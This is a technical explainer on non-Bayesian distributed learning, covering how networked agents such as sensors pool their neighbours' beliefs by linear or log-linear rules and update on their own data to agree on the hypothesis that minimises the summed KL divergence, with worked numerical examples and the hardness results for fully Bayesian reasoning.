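# Non-Bayesian distributed learning: how networked agents agree on the hypothesis that best explains their combined observations

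## What are the agents trying to agree on?

Non-Bayesian distributed learning is a family of procedures that let a network of agents, each with its own stream of data, agree on the answer to a question that a single agent may be unable to settle alone. The agents can be sensors, robots or people, and they choose among a fixed list of candidate explanations. In every round, each agent averages its neighbours' current opinions with its own and updates on its newest observation by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of data. No agent collects everybody's data or needs a map of the network. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, proposed such a scheme to model how opinions form in a society, and engineers have since adapted it to networks of devices.

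### Sensors, hypotheses and beliefs

One example is finding a hidden transmitter, which Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015) use to test their methods in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*. Several sensors sit at different places in a field. In every round, each sensor gets a noisy reading of its distance to the transmitter but not its direction, so a sensor working alone can only place the transmitter somewhere on a ring around itself. The sensors can exchange messages, but not every pair is linked. In the smallest version there are three sensors, and sensor 2 is linked to sensors 1 and 3, which are not linked to each other. To limit the search to finitely many answers, the sensors treat each point of a grid over the field as a hypothesis about where the transmitter is. A 3 × 3 grid gives 9 hypotheses, and the 100 × 100 grid that Nedić and colleagues use with 20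 sensors gives 10,000.

In general, there are n agents and a set Θ of m hypotheses, and θ stands for any one of them. In round t, agent i makes an observation sᵢ,ₜ, drawn at random from a distribution fᵢ that is the same in every round and unknown to the agent. For each hypothesis θ, the agent has a likelihood model ℓᵢ(s|θ), which is the probability it would give to observation s if θ were true. A sensor's model for a grid point is a bell-shaped curve centred on the distance from the sensor to that point. Each agent knows its own models and need not know anyone else's.

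Agent i's belief in round t, written μᵢ,ₜ(θ), is a probability distribution over the hypothesis set: m numbers, none negative, that sum to 1. An agent with no neighbours would revise it by Bayes' rule alone. Dropping the index i, the rule is

μₜ₊₁(θ) = μₜ(θ) ℓ(sₜ₊₁|θ) / Σ_θ′ μₜ(θ′) ℓ(sₜ₊₁|θ′).

The agent multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the beliefs so that they sum to 1. For example, an agent might be a sensor that can read only "near" or "far", where the probability of "near" is 0.75 under hypothesis A and 0.9 under hypothesis B. The sensor starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. If the first reading is "far", the products are 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B, so the belief in A rises to 0.125/0.175, or about 0.71. If the next reading is "near", the belief in A falls to about 0.68.

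### How badly a hypothesis fits

Single readings push the belief to and fro. In the long run it is the average fit of each model to the data that decides, and the measure of average fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same finite set of outcomes, Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2016), in *A Tutorial on Distributed (Non-Bayesian) Learning*, define it as

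D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log( p(s)/q(s) ).

Here p is the distribution the data really come from and q is the model. The divergence is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose the crude sensor actually reads "near" half the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence for A is 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) = 0.144, and the same sum for B is 0.511, so A is the better model, though both are wrong. Swapping p and q changes the figure for B to 0.368, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is also infinite if a model gives probability zero to something that does happen. Most analyses exclude that case by assumption, since one such observation would rule out a hypothesis entirely.

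The difference between 0.511 and 0.144 determines how fast an agent using Bayes' rule comes to favour A over B. Each reading multiplies the odds of A against B by ℓ(s|A)/ℓ(s|B), and the logarithm of this factor averages D(f‖ℓ(·|B)) − D(f‖ℓ(·|A)), which is 0.367 per round. After 100 readings, the odds in favour of A will typically have grown by a factor of roughly e³⁶·⁷, or about 10¹⁶. A lone Bayesian agent therefore ends up nearly certain of whichever hypothesis has the smallest divergence from its data, even if that hypothesis is false.

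### The common objective

For a group, the natural target is the hypothesis that such an agent would settle on if it had everybody's data. Nedić and colleagues write the objective as

minimise over θ: F(θ) = Σᵢ D( fᵢ ‖ ℓᵢ(·|θ) ).

The divergences add up because the agents' observations are independent. The probability of the whole group's observations in a round is then the product of the individual probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest F. If several hypotheses tie, the agents look for the set of best hypotheses. No agent can compute F, or even its own term in it, because nobody knows the distributions fᵢ. The agents have to find the minimum using their data and the messages they exchange.

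Nedić and colleagues give an example with two agents. Both agents' observations are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 1 for agent 1 and mean 2 for agent 2. Each of three hypotheses predicts a mean for each agent. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference of their means, so the sums are easy to check.

| Hypothesis | Predicted means (agent 1, agent 2) | Divergence for agent 1 | Divergence for agent 2 | Sum |
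|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Agent 1 cannot distinguish hypothesis 1 from hypothesis 2, however many observations it makes, because one predicts a mean half a unit too low and the other a mean half a unit too high. Agent 2 cannot distinguish hypothesis 2 from hypothesis 3 for the same reason. Their combined observations clearly favor hypothesis 2, even though it predicts the wrong mean for both agents.

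The group's answer can also go against an agent's own data. If one number in the table were changed so that hypothesis 1 predicted a mean of 1 for agent 1, hypothesis 1 would fit agent 1's data perfectly, and agent 1 alone would become certain of it. But the sum for hypothesis 1 would still be 2, because it fits agent 2's data so badly, and hypothesis 2 would remain the best at 0.25. Nedić and colleagues use the term "conflicting models" for cases where the agents' individual best hypotheses differ from the group's. Because the group compares sums rather than counting votes, one agent whose data are strong evidence against a hypothesis can outweigh several whose data mildly favour it.

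In the simpler of the two situations distinguished in the literature, some hypothesis θ* is exactly true, meaning that it matches the distribution of every agent's data, so F(θ*) = 0. Whether the group can find θ* depends on global identifiability. *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (Kayaalp and Sayed, 2023) defines this as the condition that, for every wrong hypothesis θ, at least one agent i has D( ℓᵢ(·|θ*) ‖ ℓᵢ(·|θ) ) > 0, so that agent's data can be used to distinguish θ from θ*. This can be a different agent for each θ. The group does not need local identifiability, the much stronger condition that each agent could find θ* alone.

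Suppose a sensor sits at the corner (0, 0) of a 3 × 3 grid whose columns and rows are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The points (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally far from it, so its readings can't distinguish them. A second sensor at the corner (2, 0) can, because its distances to them are √5 and 1, but it can't distinguish some other pairs. Together the two sensors can distinguish all nine points, so the problem is globally identifiable. It remains so if a third sensor with a broken receiver joins the network. *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning*, by Molavi and Jadbabaie, uses the name in its title for this condition and proves that learning in the model of Jadbabaie and colleagues requires it.

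The other situation is misspecification, in which no hypothesis in the set matches the true distribution of the data. The two-agent example is misspecified, and so is almost any real search on a grid, since a transmitter is unlikely to be exactly on a grid point. The agents then cannot learn the true distribution, but the best hypothesis is still well defined because the objective F still has a minimum.

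### Reaching agreement by averaging

The objective fixes what the agents should agree on, and the device that brings them together is repeated averaging. The classic model is that of the statistician Morris DeGroot, in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), though Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, trace the idea back to sociologists and mathematicians of the 1950s. Each agent starts with a number xᵢ(0), say its estimate of some probability. In every round it replaces its number by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

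xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

The weight aᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives agent j. It is zero if i does not hear from j, and each agent's weights sum to 1. Set out in a table with one row per agent, the weights form the weight matrix. Wolitzky (2022), in *Lecture 5*, of a course on networks, works through this one:

| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
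| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

If agent 1 starts at 1 and the other two start at 0, the numbers after one round are 0.333, 0.5 and 0; after two, 0.278, 0.417 and 0.125; after three, 0.273, 0.347 and 0.198. All three converge to 3/11, or about 0.273.

An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so the highest number in the network can never rise and the lowest can never fall. Golub and Jackson add that, while agents disagree, some agent with the lowest number hears from one with a higher number, and some agent with the highest number hears from one with a lower number, so the highest and lowest numbers move towards each other. Two rounds of Wolitzky's matrix are enough to bound how fast this happens. After two rounds, each agent's new number is a weighted average of all three old numbers, and direct calculation shows that every weight is at least 1/8. Any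 two agents therefore have at least 3/8 of their weighting in common, and only the remaining 5/8 can make their new numbers differ. So the gap between the highest and lowest numbers shrinks to at most 5/8 of its size every two rounds, and it goes to zero. In the example it shrinks faster, from 1 to 0.29.

The same argument works in any strongly connected network, meaning one in which information can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries. The exception is when the agents' numbers cycle. For example, if agent 1 listens only to agents 2 and 3, and they listen only to agent 1, the starting numbers 1, 0, 0 become 0, 1, 1, then 1, 0, 0 again, and so on forever. Wolitzky notes that a strongly connected network avoids such cycling if at least one agent keeps some weight on its own number.

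In the main example, agent 1 started at 1 and the others at 0, so the consensus of 3/11 is also the share that agent 1's opinion has in the outcome. This share is its influence, π₁. Agents 2 and 3 each have an influence of 4/11. For any starting numbers, the consensus is Σᵢ πᵢ xᵢ(0). The influences sum to 1 and solve the equations πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ aᵢⱼ, so an agent's influence is the total weight it receives, with each weight multiplied by the giver's own influence. All agents have the same influence, 1/n, exactly when the weight matrix is doubly stochastic, which means that its rows and columns all sum to 1. The matrix in the table above is not doubly stochastic, because its first column sums to 5/6.

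Agents can arrange equal influence without central planning. With Metropolis weights, two neighbours give each other the weight 1/(d + 1), where d is the larger of their neighbour counts, and each agent keeps the remaining weight for itself. For the three sensors with sensor 2 in the middle, this gives the rows (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). Starting from 1, 0, 0, the numbers now go to 2/3, 1/3, 0, then to 5/9, 1/3, 1/9, and converge to the plain average of 1/3. Each sensor only has to learn how many neighbours its neighbours have. Equal influence matters because the objective F counts every agent's divergence equally, so Nedić and colleagues assume doubly stochastic weights.

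DeGroot's agents each start with one opinion and receive no new data, so those first opinions limit how accurate their consensus can be. Golub and Jackson showed that for such a group to come close to the truth from independent noisy estimates, it must be large, and the influence of its most influential member must shrink towards zero as the group grows. In non-Bayesian learning, agents receive new data in every round. Jadbabaie and colleagues call this the main difference from DeGroot's model, and it is why a network of fixed size, even three sensors, can learn.

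### Why the agents do not reason as full Bayesians

Bayes' rule in principle covers every kind of evidence, including other agents' opinions, so averaging opinions looks like a crude substitute for it. If every agent saw every raw observation, each could do a fully Bayesian calculation simply by multiplying all the likelihoods together. The calculation becomes difficult when an agent sees only what its neighbours currently believe.

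To treat a neighbour's belief as evidence, an agent has to work out which observations could have produced it. That requires knowing the neighbour's likelihood models, whom the neighbour listens to, those agents' models and contacts, and so on through the network. Jadbabaie and colleagues observe that an agent without this knowledge would have to hold and update beliefs about the network's structure and other agents' models as well as about θ. A sensor dropped into a field has no obvious way to start forming those beliefs.

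Even with this knowledge, the agent must avoid counting the same information again when it arrives more than once. Suppose that sensor C has data that favour "east" over "west" by 3 to 1. Sensors A and B have no data of their own, and both adopt C's odds. Sensor D then hears 3 to 1 from each of them. If D treats the two reports as independent evidence, it multiplies them and gets 9 to 1, although the whole network's evidence supports only 3 to 1. Averaging the reports avoids this inflation and gives 3 to 1, but it also gives 3 to 1 when A and B have independent data and 9 to 1 would be right. A full Bayesian would get both cases right, but only by reconstructing who had heard what from whom. Where messages travel in both directions, it would also have to recognise its own earlier opinions when they came back to it.

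Researchers had long assumed that this reconstruction is computationally intractable in general. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) proved it, even in a model that simplifies the agents' task. Everyone knows the network and everyone's likelihood models, there are only two hypotheses, and each agent receives a single private signal, 0 or 1, at the start. In each round the agents announce something to their neighbours and then update by Bayes' rule. The first announcements reveal the private signals, so in the next round each agent only has to add up the evidence from its neighbours' signals and its own. One round later, at t = 2, the problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would also solve thousands of well-studied problems for which nobody has found one. The result holds whether the agents announce only their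 best guess or their full beliefs. Even telling whether the correct belief is almost 1 or almost 0 is NP-hard.

For agents that announce best guesses, the proof encodes a known hard problem in a network. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of points that touches every line, and it is NP-hard to tell graphs that have a cover with at most 85% of the points from graphs in which every cover needs at least 99.9% of them. Hązła and colleagues create one agent for each point, with a private signal, and one agent for each line, which watches the two agents at its ends and announces 1 if at least one of them had signal 1. A final agent sees only the line agents, all of which announce 1, so it can conclude that the points with signal 1 form a vertex cover. The number of these points, and so the strength of the evidence, depends on whether the graph has a small cover. Another agent supplies opposing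 evidence, with its strength chosen so that the correct belief is near 1 in one case and near 0 in the other.

The same four researchers strengthened this result in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018). They showed that when agents announce their best guesses, the problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe this class goes well beyond NP. The researchers proved a different bound, #P-hardness, for agents that reveal their exact beliefs, which ties the problem to counting a puzzle's solutions instead of finding one. They suspect that the two versions are about equally hard. The general method in their 2017 paper lists every combination of private signals and removes those that the announcements contradict. Its running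 time contains the factor M²ⁿ⁻¹, where M is the number of possible signals and n is the number of agents. With binary signals and 20 agents, this factor is 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

These are worst-case results. They rule out an efficient method that works on every network, but an ordinary network of sensors might be tractable. The proof for best guesses uses specially built networks and combinations of signals that almost never occur. The best-guess calculation takes a manageable time if every agent directly observes everyone whose opinions could reach it indirectly. The calculation is also manageable when signals are normally distributed and agents fully reveal their beliefs. The theorems cover one signal per agent and not a stream, though fresh data in every round is unlikely to make the calculation simpler. For an ordinary sensor network, lack of knowledge is probably the more serious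 obstacle, because an agent cannot start the calculation without a map of the network and the other agents' models.

### In what sense the method is non-Bayesian

The agents depart from Bayes' rule when they pool beliefs. Each agent averages beliefs, using an arithmetic or geometric mean, and then treats the result as if it were an ordinary prior. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, call the underlying assumption imperfect recall, meaning that an agent takes its neighbours' current beliefs as a complete summary of what they know and ignores their earlier beliefs and how they reached the current ones. A full Bayesian would use that history to avoid counting evidence twice.

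Most versions still use Bayes' rule for an agent's own observations. Molavi and colleagues justify treating these differently from neighbours' beliefs by arguing that an agent knows how its own signals are distributed, whereas its neighbours' beliefs may mix many overlapping pieces of information. Keeping Bayes' rule here also helps the theory, because any difference from the results of fully Bayesian learning must then come from the pooling. A few models relax Bayes' rule even for an agent's own observations. The tutorial by Nedić and colleagues describes a single agent that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one, or overshoots it. An agent that under-reacts still finds the true hypothesis if it fixes the size of each step before it sees the new observation, but one that over-reacts can, with positive probability, become convinced of a false hypothesis.

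## How does an agent combine its neighbours' beliefs with its own data?

In each round, an agent combines its own belief, its neighbours' beliefs and one new observation into a new belief. The main rules for doing this differ in whether the agent takes an arithmetic or a geometric average of beliefs, and in whether it averages before or after applying Bayes' rule.

### The linear rule

Jadbabaie and colleagues use an arithmetic average. At the start of round t + 1, agent i already has its neighbours' beliefs from round t. It then makes a new observation and uses Bayes' rule to compute bᵢ,ₜ₊₁, the belief it would hold if it had no neighbours.

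It then averages this updated belief with its neighbours' old beliefs:

μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ) = aᵢᵢ bᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ μⱼ,ₜ(θ).

The agent's weights sum to 1, so the combined belief is a probability distribution and needs no rescaling. The agent uses only the weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs, so it need not remember which neighbour sent which belief. Jadbabaie and colleagues have the agents exchange beliefs instead of raw observations because all the beliefs concern the same set of hypotheses, whereas an agent may not know how to interpret another agent's observations.

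The formula reduces to Bayes' rule if aᵢᵢ is 1, because the agent then ignores its neighbours, and to DeGroot's model if no new information arrives. Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011) point out both special cases in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*. They defend the formula partly as a description of how people update their beliefs, citing studies in which people depart from Bayes' rule, and partly as a practical algorithm for sensor networks.

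The weight aᵢᵢ applies to the agent's updated belief, and so to the new observation as well. An agent that relies heavily on its neighbours therefore makes little use of its own latest reading. Another linear version, which Nedić and colleagues compare with this one, has the agent average first and then apply Bayes' rule to the average:

μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ μⱼ,ₜ(θ).

The sum now includes agent i itself, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the m numbers so that they add up to 1. Here the agent gives the new observation full weight, however much weight it gives its neighbours.

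### The log-linear rule

The alternative is a weighted geometric average. The agent multiplies the beliefs together, each raised to the power of its weight, and then multiplies by the likelihood of its own observation:

μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ) · Πⱼ μⱼ,ₜ(θ)^aᵢⱼ.

An agent that gets no reading in some round leaves out the likelihood and only pools. The rule looks simpler in terms of odds. For any two hypotheses θ and θ′, dividing one belief by the other cancels the rescaling, and taking logarithms gives

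log( μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ)/μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ′) ) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log( μⱼ,ₜ(θ)/μⱼ,ₜ(θ′) ) + log( ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ)/ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ′) ).

So the agents run DeGroot's averaging on their log-odds, and each adds the log-odds of its new evidence in every round. Because these are sums, the standard theorems about averages of random numbers apply directly. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference*, note that the linear rule, which can't be written as such a sum, is much harder to analyse.

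The arithmetic and geometric averages differ most when an agent thinks a hypothesis is very improbable. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and one agent gives the first a probability of 0.5 while another gives it 0.01. With equal weights, the arithmetic average is 0.255 and the geometric average, after rescaling, is 0.091. If the second agent lowers its probability to 0.001, the arithmetic average falls only to 0.251, but the geometric average falls to 0.031. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities, and suggests that it may be why geometric pooling typically does better on real-world forecasts. Arithmetic pooling also has a good record, since it is simple and more elaborate methods often overfit.

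Under the log-linear rule, a single belief of exactly zero makes the geometric average zero, whatever the other agents believe. Kayaalp and colleagues call this veto power. Every agent must therefore start with a positive belief in any hypothesis it does not want to exclude permanently. Under the linear rule, one agent with a positive belief is enough to keep a hypothesis under consideration.

The log-linear rule also makes it easier to combine beliefs from agents with different amounts of data. An agent with a hundred readings will usually have more extreme log-odds than an agent with ten, so its belief already reflects how much data it has. *Distributed Estimation and Learning over Heterogeneous Networks* (2016) concludes that log-linear weights can stay fixed when data set sizes vary, while linear weights need adjusting.

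### One round in numbers

Suppose agent 1 holds the belief (0.8, 0.2) over hypotheses A and B, and agent 2 holds (0.5, 0.5). Each agent gives weight 1/2 to its own belief and 1/2 to the other's. Agent 1 then makes an observation that has probability 0.3 under A and 0.6 under B.

Under the log-linear rule, agent 1 takes the square roots of 0.8 × 0.5 and 0.2 × 0.5, which are 0.632 and 0.316. Their ratio is 2 to 1, so the pooled belief is (2/3, 1/3). Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 0.2 for both hypotheses, so the new belief is (1/2, 1/2). In log-odds, agent 1 halves log 4 to get log 2, then subtracts log 2 for the observation, which leaves 0.

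If agent 1 pools linearly instead, it starts from (0.65, 0.35). The products are 0.195 and 0.21, which normalise to a new belief of about (0.48, 0.52). This belief slightly favours B, whereas the other rule gives a balanced one.

The gap arises because the arithmetic average in effect gives more weight to whichever agent has the higher belief in the hypothesis. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) measures this effect as the percentage by which the average rises when one agent's belief rises by 1%. For hypothesis A, the average rises by 0.62% for agent 1 and 0.38% for agent 2. For hypothesis B, it rises by 0.29% for agent 1 and 0.71% for agent 2. Under geometric pooling, all four figures are 0.5% before rescaling.

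Both averages belong to the family (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ^ξ)^(1/ξ), where the xⱼ are the beliefs in one hypothesis. The average is arithmetic when ξ is 1, geometric in the limit as ξ approaches 0, and harmonic when ξ is −1. In the example, the harmonic average leads to a final belief of about (0.52, 0.48), which leans towards A by as much as the linear result leans towards B. As ξ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the lowest belief, and a few researchers use this minimum as their rule.

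### Updating first, and sending likelihoods

In *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014) reverse the order of the steps in the log-linear rule. In every round, each agent makes an observation, updates its private belief by Bayes' rule, sends the result to its neighbours as its public belief, and takes the geometric average of the public beliefs, its own included, as its new private belief.

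The two versions repeat the same steps and differ only in the step at which we read off an agent's belief. Each public belief is a likelihood times a private belief, and that private belief is a geometric average of the previous round's public beliefs, so the public beliefs follow the log-linear rule exactly from one round to the next.

Other versions pool likelihoods. In the one that Nedić and colleagues describe, each agent keeps its belief to itself and sends its neighbours the m likelihoods of its newest observation. It then multiplies its own belief by the geometric average of the likelihoods it has received and its own:

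μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ μᵢ,ₜ(θ) · Πⱼ ℓⱼ(sⱼ,ₜ₊₁|θ)^aᵢⱼ.

With a fixed network and one exchange per round, this formula brings in data only from direct neighbours. The tutorial by Nedić and colleagues covers a related method that spreads data further. Each agent keeps a running total of log-likelihoods for each hypothesis. When two neighbours make contact, both replace their totals with the average of the two, and each adds the log-likelihoods of its newest observation. The agents compute beliefs from these totals as needed. If every agent starts with equal belief in all hypotheses and the step size is 1, this method is equivalent to the log-linear rule, because a log-belief is then such a total plus a constant.

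Suppose that agent 2 in the example also gets a reading, but one that is equally probable under A and B. After one round, the versions give these beliefs in A:

| Version | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: update own belief, then average with neighbours' old beliefs | 0.583 | 0.650 |
| Linear: average, then update | 0.481 | 0.650 |
| Log-linear: average, then update | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Log-linear: update, then average | 0.586 | 0.586 |
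| Own belief times pooled likelihoods | 0.739 | 0.414 |

What the agents should believe depends on where their old beliefs came from. Suppose agent 1 reached odds of 4 to 1 from its own earlier data and agent 2 has seen nothing. Combining those odds with the 1 to 2 from agent 1's new reading gives 2 to 1, so both agents should hold a belief of 0.667. Agent 2 has this figure in the third row only by coincidence, since it has not yet heard about the new reading. Averaging with an agent that has no data pulls agent 1 towards 0.5, as if the lack of data were evidence that the two hypotheses are equally likely.

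In each of the last three rows, however, the two agents' log-odds still add up to log 2, which is all the evidence in the network. These versions preserve the total because the weights are doubly stochastic, and only divide it differently between the agents. The two linear versions do not preserve it. Under the two log-linear versions, later rounds of averaging even out the division. Agents that pool only the likelihoods of new observations never share their old beliefs, so agent 1's earlier evidence stays with agent 1.

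### The log-linear rule as an optimisation step

One argument for the log-linear rule is that it solves the same kind of problem as Bayes' rule. A lone Bayesian agent's new belief is the distribution p that minimises

D(p‖μₜ) − Σ_θ p(θ) log ℓ(sₜ₊₁|θ).

The first term penalises moving away from the old belief, and the second rewards giving probability to hypotheses that explain the new observation. To extend this to a network, Nedić and colleagues replace the distance from one old belief by a weighted sum of distances from the neighbours' beliefs and the agent's own:

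G(p) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ D(p‖μⱼ,ₜ) − Σ_θ p(θ) log ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ).

Finding the minimum takes only a few lines. Writing out the divergences, and using the fact that the weights sum to 1, gives

G(p) = Σ_θ p(θ) [ log p(θ) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log μⱼ,ₜ(θ) − log ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ) ].

The last two terms in the brackets are minus the logarithm of ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ) Πⱼ μⱼ,ₜ(θ)^aᵢⱼ, which is the log-linear rule before rescaling. Let Z be the sum of this product over all hypotheses and let q be the product divided by Z. Then

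G(p) = D(p‖q) − log Z.

Z does not depend on p, and D(p‖q) is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The minimum is therefore at p = q, the belief that the log-linear rule produces.

*Distributed Learning for Cooperative Inference* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, 2017) connects this update to stochastic mirror descent, a standard method for minimising a function that one can observe only through random samples. Each step balances moving in the direction that seems to lower the function against staying close to the current point, and the user chooses how to measure closeness.

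To apply the method, they let the agent choose a distribution p over hypotheses instead of a single one, and minimise the average Σ_θ p(θ) F(θ). The minimum puts all the probability on the best hypotheses, so nothing changes in what the agents are looking for. For a lone agent, F(θ) is a constant minus the average log-likelihood of the data under θ. The agent does not know that average, but −log ℓ(sₜ₊₁|θ) is an estimate of the part that varies with θ, and it is correct on average. One step of mirror descent then minimises

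−Σ_θ p(θ) log ℓ(sₜ₊₁|θ) + (1/α) D(p‖μₜ),

where α is the step size. With α = 1 the solution is Bayes' rule, and other values raise the likelihood to the power α. Replacing D(p‖μₜ) by the weighted sum over neighbours gives the log-linear rule.

This argument for the geometric average depends heavily on using D(p‖μⱼ) to measure disagreement with neighbour j. KL divergence is not symmetric, and minimising Σⱼ aᵢⱼ D(μⱼ‖p) instead gives the arithmetic average, or linear pool. D(p‖μⱼ) is infinite if p gives any probability to a hypothesis that neighbour j has excluded, which is why a single neighbour can veto a hypothesis under the geometric average. D(μⱼ‖p) is infinite if p excludes a hypothesis that neighbour j still thinks possible, so the linear pool keeps every such hypothesis.

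The log-linear direction is preferable because a lone agent that minimised D(μₜ‖p) minus the expected log-likelihood would not recover Bayes' rule. The derivation therefore makes a good case for the log-linear rule as the natural extension of Bayes' rule within this framework. But the function being minimised only determines which hypothesis the agents should end up with. It does not show that an agent who assigns a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 along the way is justified in choosing that value.

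### Pooling and updating in either order

A much older argument comes from the study of expert panels. Suppose a panel has to give a single opinion and is about to learn the result of an experiment. The members could pool their opinions and then update the pooled opinion, or they could update their own opinions and then pool them. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish use Madansky's term "externally Bayesian" for a pooling method that gives the same answer both ways.

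Geometric pooling gives the same result whether the panel's members update before or after pooling. If all members update on a result s with the same likelihood ℓ(s|θ), member j's belief becomes μⱼ(θ) ℓ(s|θ)/Zⱼ, where Zⱼ is its rescaling constant. In the geometric average, the likelihood appears once for each member, raised to that member's weight. The weights sum to 1, so these factors multiply to ℓ(s|θ), just as if the panel had pooled first. Each Zⱼ is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in the final rescaling.

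A panel that pools linearly could reach a different conclusion depending on whether its members average or update first. In the example, if agents 1 and 2 both update on the observation with likelihoods 0.3 and 0.6, they move to (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The arithmetic average of these is (1/2, 1/2), but averaging first gave (0.48, 0.52). The geometric average is also (1/2, 1/2), which matches the result of averaging first.

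Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the geometric average with non-negative weights that sum to 1 is the only externally Bayesian pooling method. The result is a little weaker for a finite hypothesis set. The review *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) notes that external Bayesianity and one further axiom then still allow pooling formulas with negative weights.

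External Bayesianity covers evidence that everyone shares, whereas agents in a network mostly have private evidence. When Nedić and colleagues prove that the log-linear rule is externally Bayesian, they have agent i update every neighbour's belief on agent i's own observation. Their proof therefore shows only that agent i can apply its own likelihood before or after it averages the beliefs it has received. When agents update on their separate observations, the result depends on whether they update before or after pooling, as the third and fourth rows of the table show.

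For private evidence, external Bayesianity can even be misleading, because averaging understates independent evidence, as in the earlier example of sensor D. The property is best read as a consistency requirement that linear pooling fails, not as proof that geometric pooling extracts the right amount of information from private data.

### Deriving the rule from axioms

Molavi and colleagues start from assumptions about how people reason and derive the formula for pooling beliefs. Their main assumption is imperfect recall, which means that an agent uses its neighbours' latest beliefs but not their earlier ones. They add three more. Label neutrality means that renaming the hypotheses doesn't change how an agent pools beliefs. Monotonicity means that if a neighbour's belief in θ rises and its belief in every other hypothesis stays the same or falls, the agent's pooled belief in θ rises too.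 Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the pooled odds of A against B depend only on the neighbours' odds of A against B, not on their beliefs about other hypotheses.

With at least three hypotheses, these assumptions imply that the pooled log-odds are a weighted sum of the neighbours' log-odds, with positive weights. By independence and label neutrality, a single function h turns the neighbours' odds on any pair of hypotheses into the agent's pooled odds on that pair. The odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so h must satisfy h(xy) = h(x) h(y), where x and y are lists of the neighbours' odds. The only continuous functions that do this are products of powers, x₁^a₁ x₂^a₂ and so on, and monotonicity makes the powers positive. This argument needs a third hypothesis, so with only two, independence places no restriction on the rule.

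The linear rule must then break one of the assumptions, and it breaks independence. Suppose agent 1 assigns probabilities (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) to A, B and C, and agent 2 assigns (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Their odds of A against B are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, as in the earlier example, and geometric pooling again gives 2 to 1. Linear pooling gives (0.265, 0.235, 0.5), so the odds of A against B are only 1.13 to 1, compared with 1.86 to 1 when C was not an option. Agent 1 puts so much probability on C that its preference for A over B has little effect on the average.

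To derive the linear rule, Molavi and colleagues replace independence with separability, which means that the pooled belief in θ depends only on the neighbours' beliefs in θ. Together with the other assumptions, this leads to an arithmetic average, possibly with a constant added. Since each rule follows from a different notion of independence, the choice between them depends on which notion is more plausible.

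Independence of irrelevant alternatives is doubtful as a description of people. Someone who firmly believes C may have given little thought to the choice between A and B, so a listener could reasonably discount their opinion on it. Label neutrality fails when people have a stake in the outcome. A patient who hopes that a lump is harmless may weigh the same reports differently if the words "harmless" and "dangerous" are swapped. Monotonicity fails when someone distrusts a neighbour so much that the neighbour's belief in a hypothesis makes them believe it less.

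Imperfect recall is a more plausible assumption, but it is still too strong, because people notice when a friend repeats last week's opinion. However, Oukaci and colleagues observe that people rarely keep track of who told what to whom. The theory also assumes that agents see each other's full beliefs, or actions detailed enough to reveal them. These doubts matter less for sensors, because a designer can build them to satisfy the assumptions.

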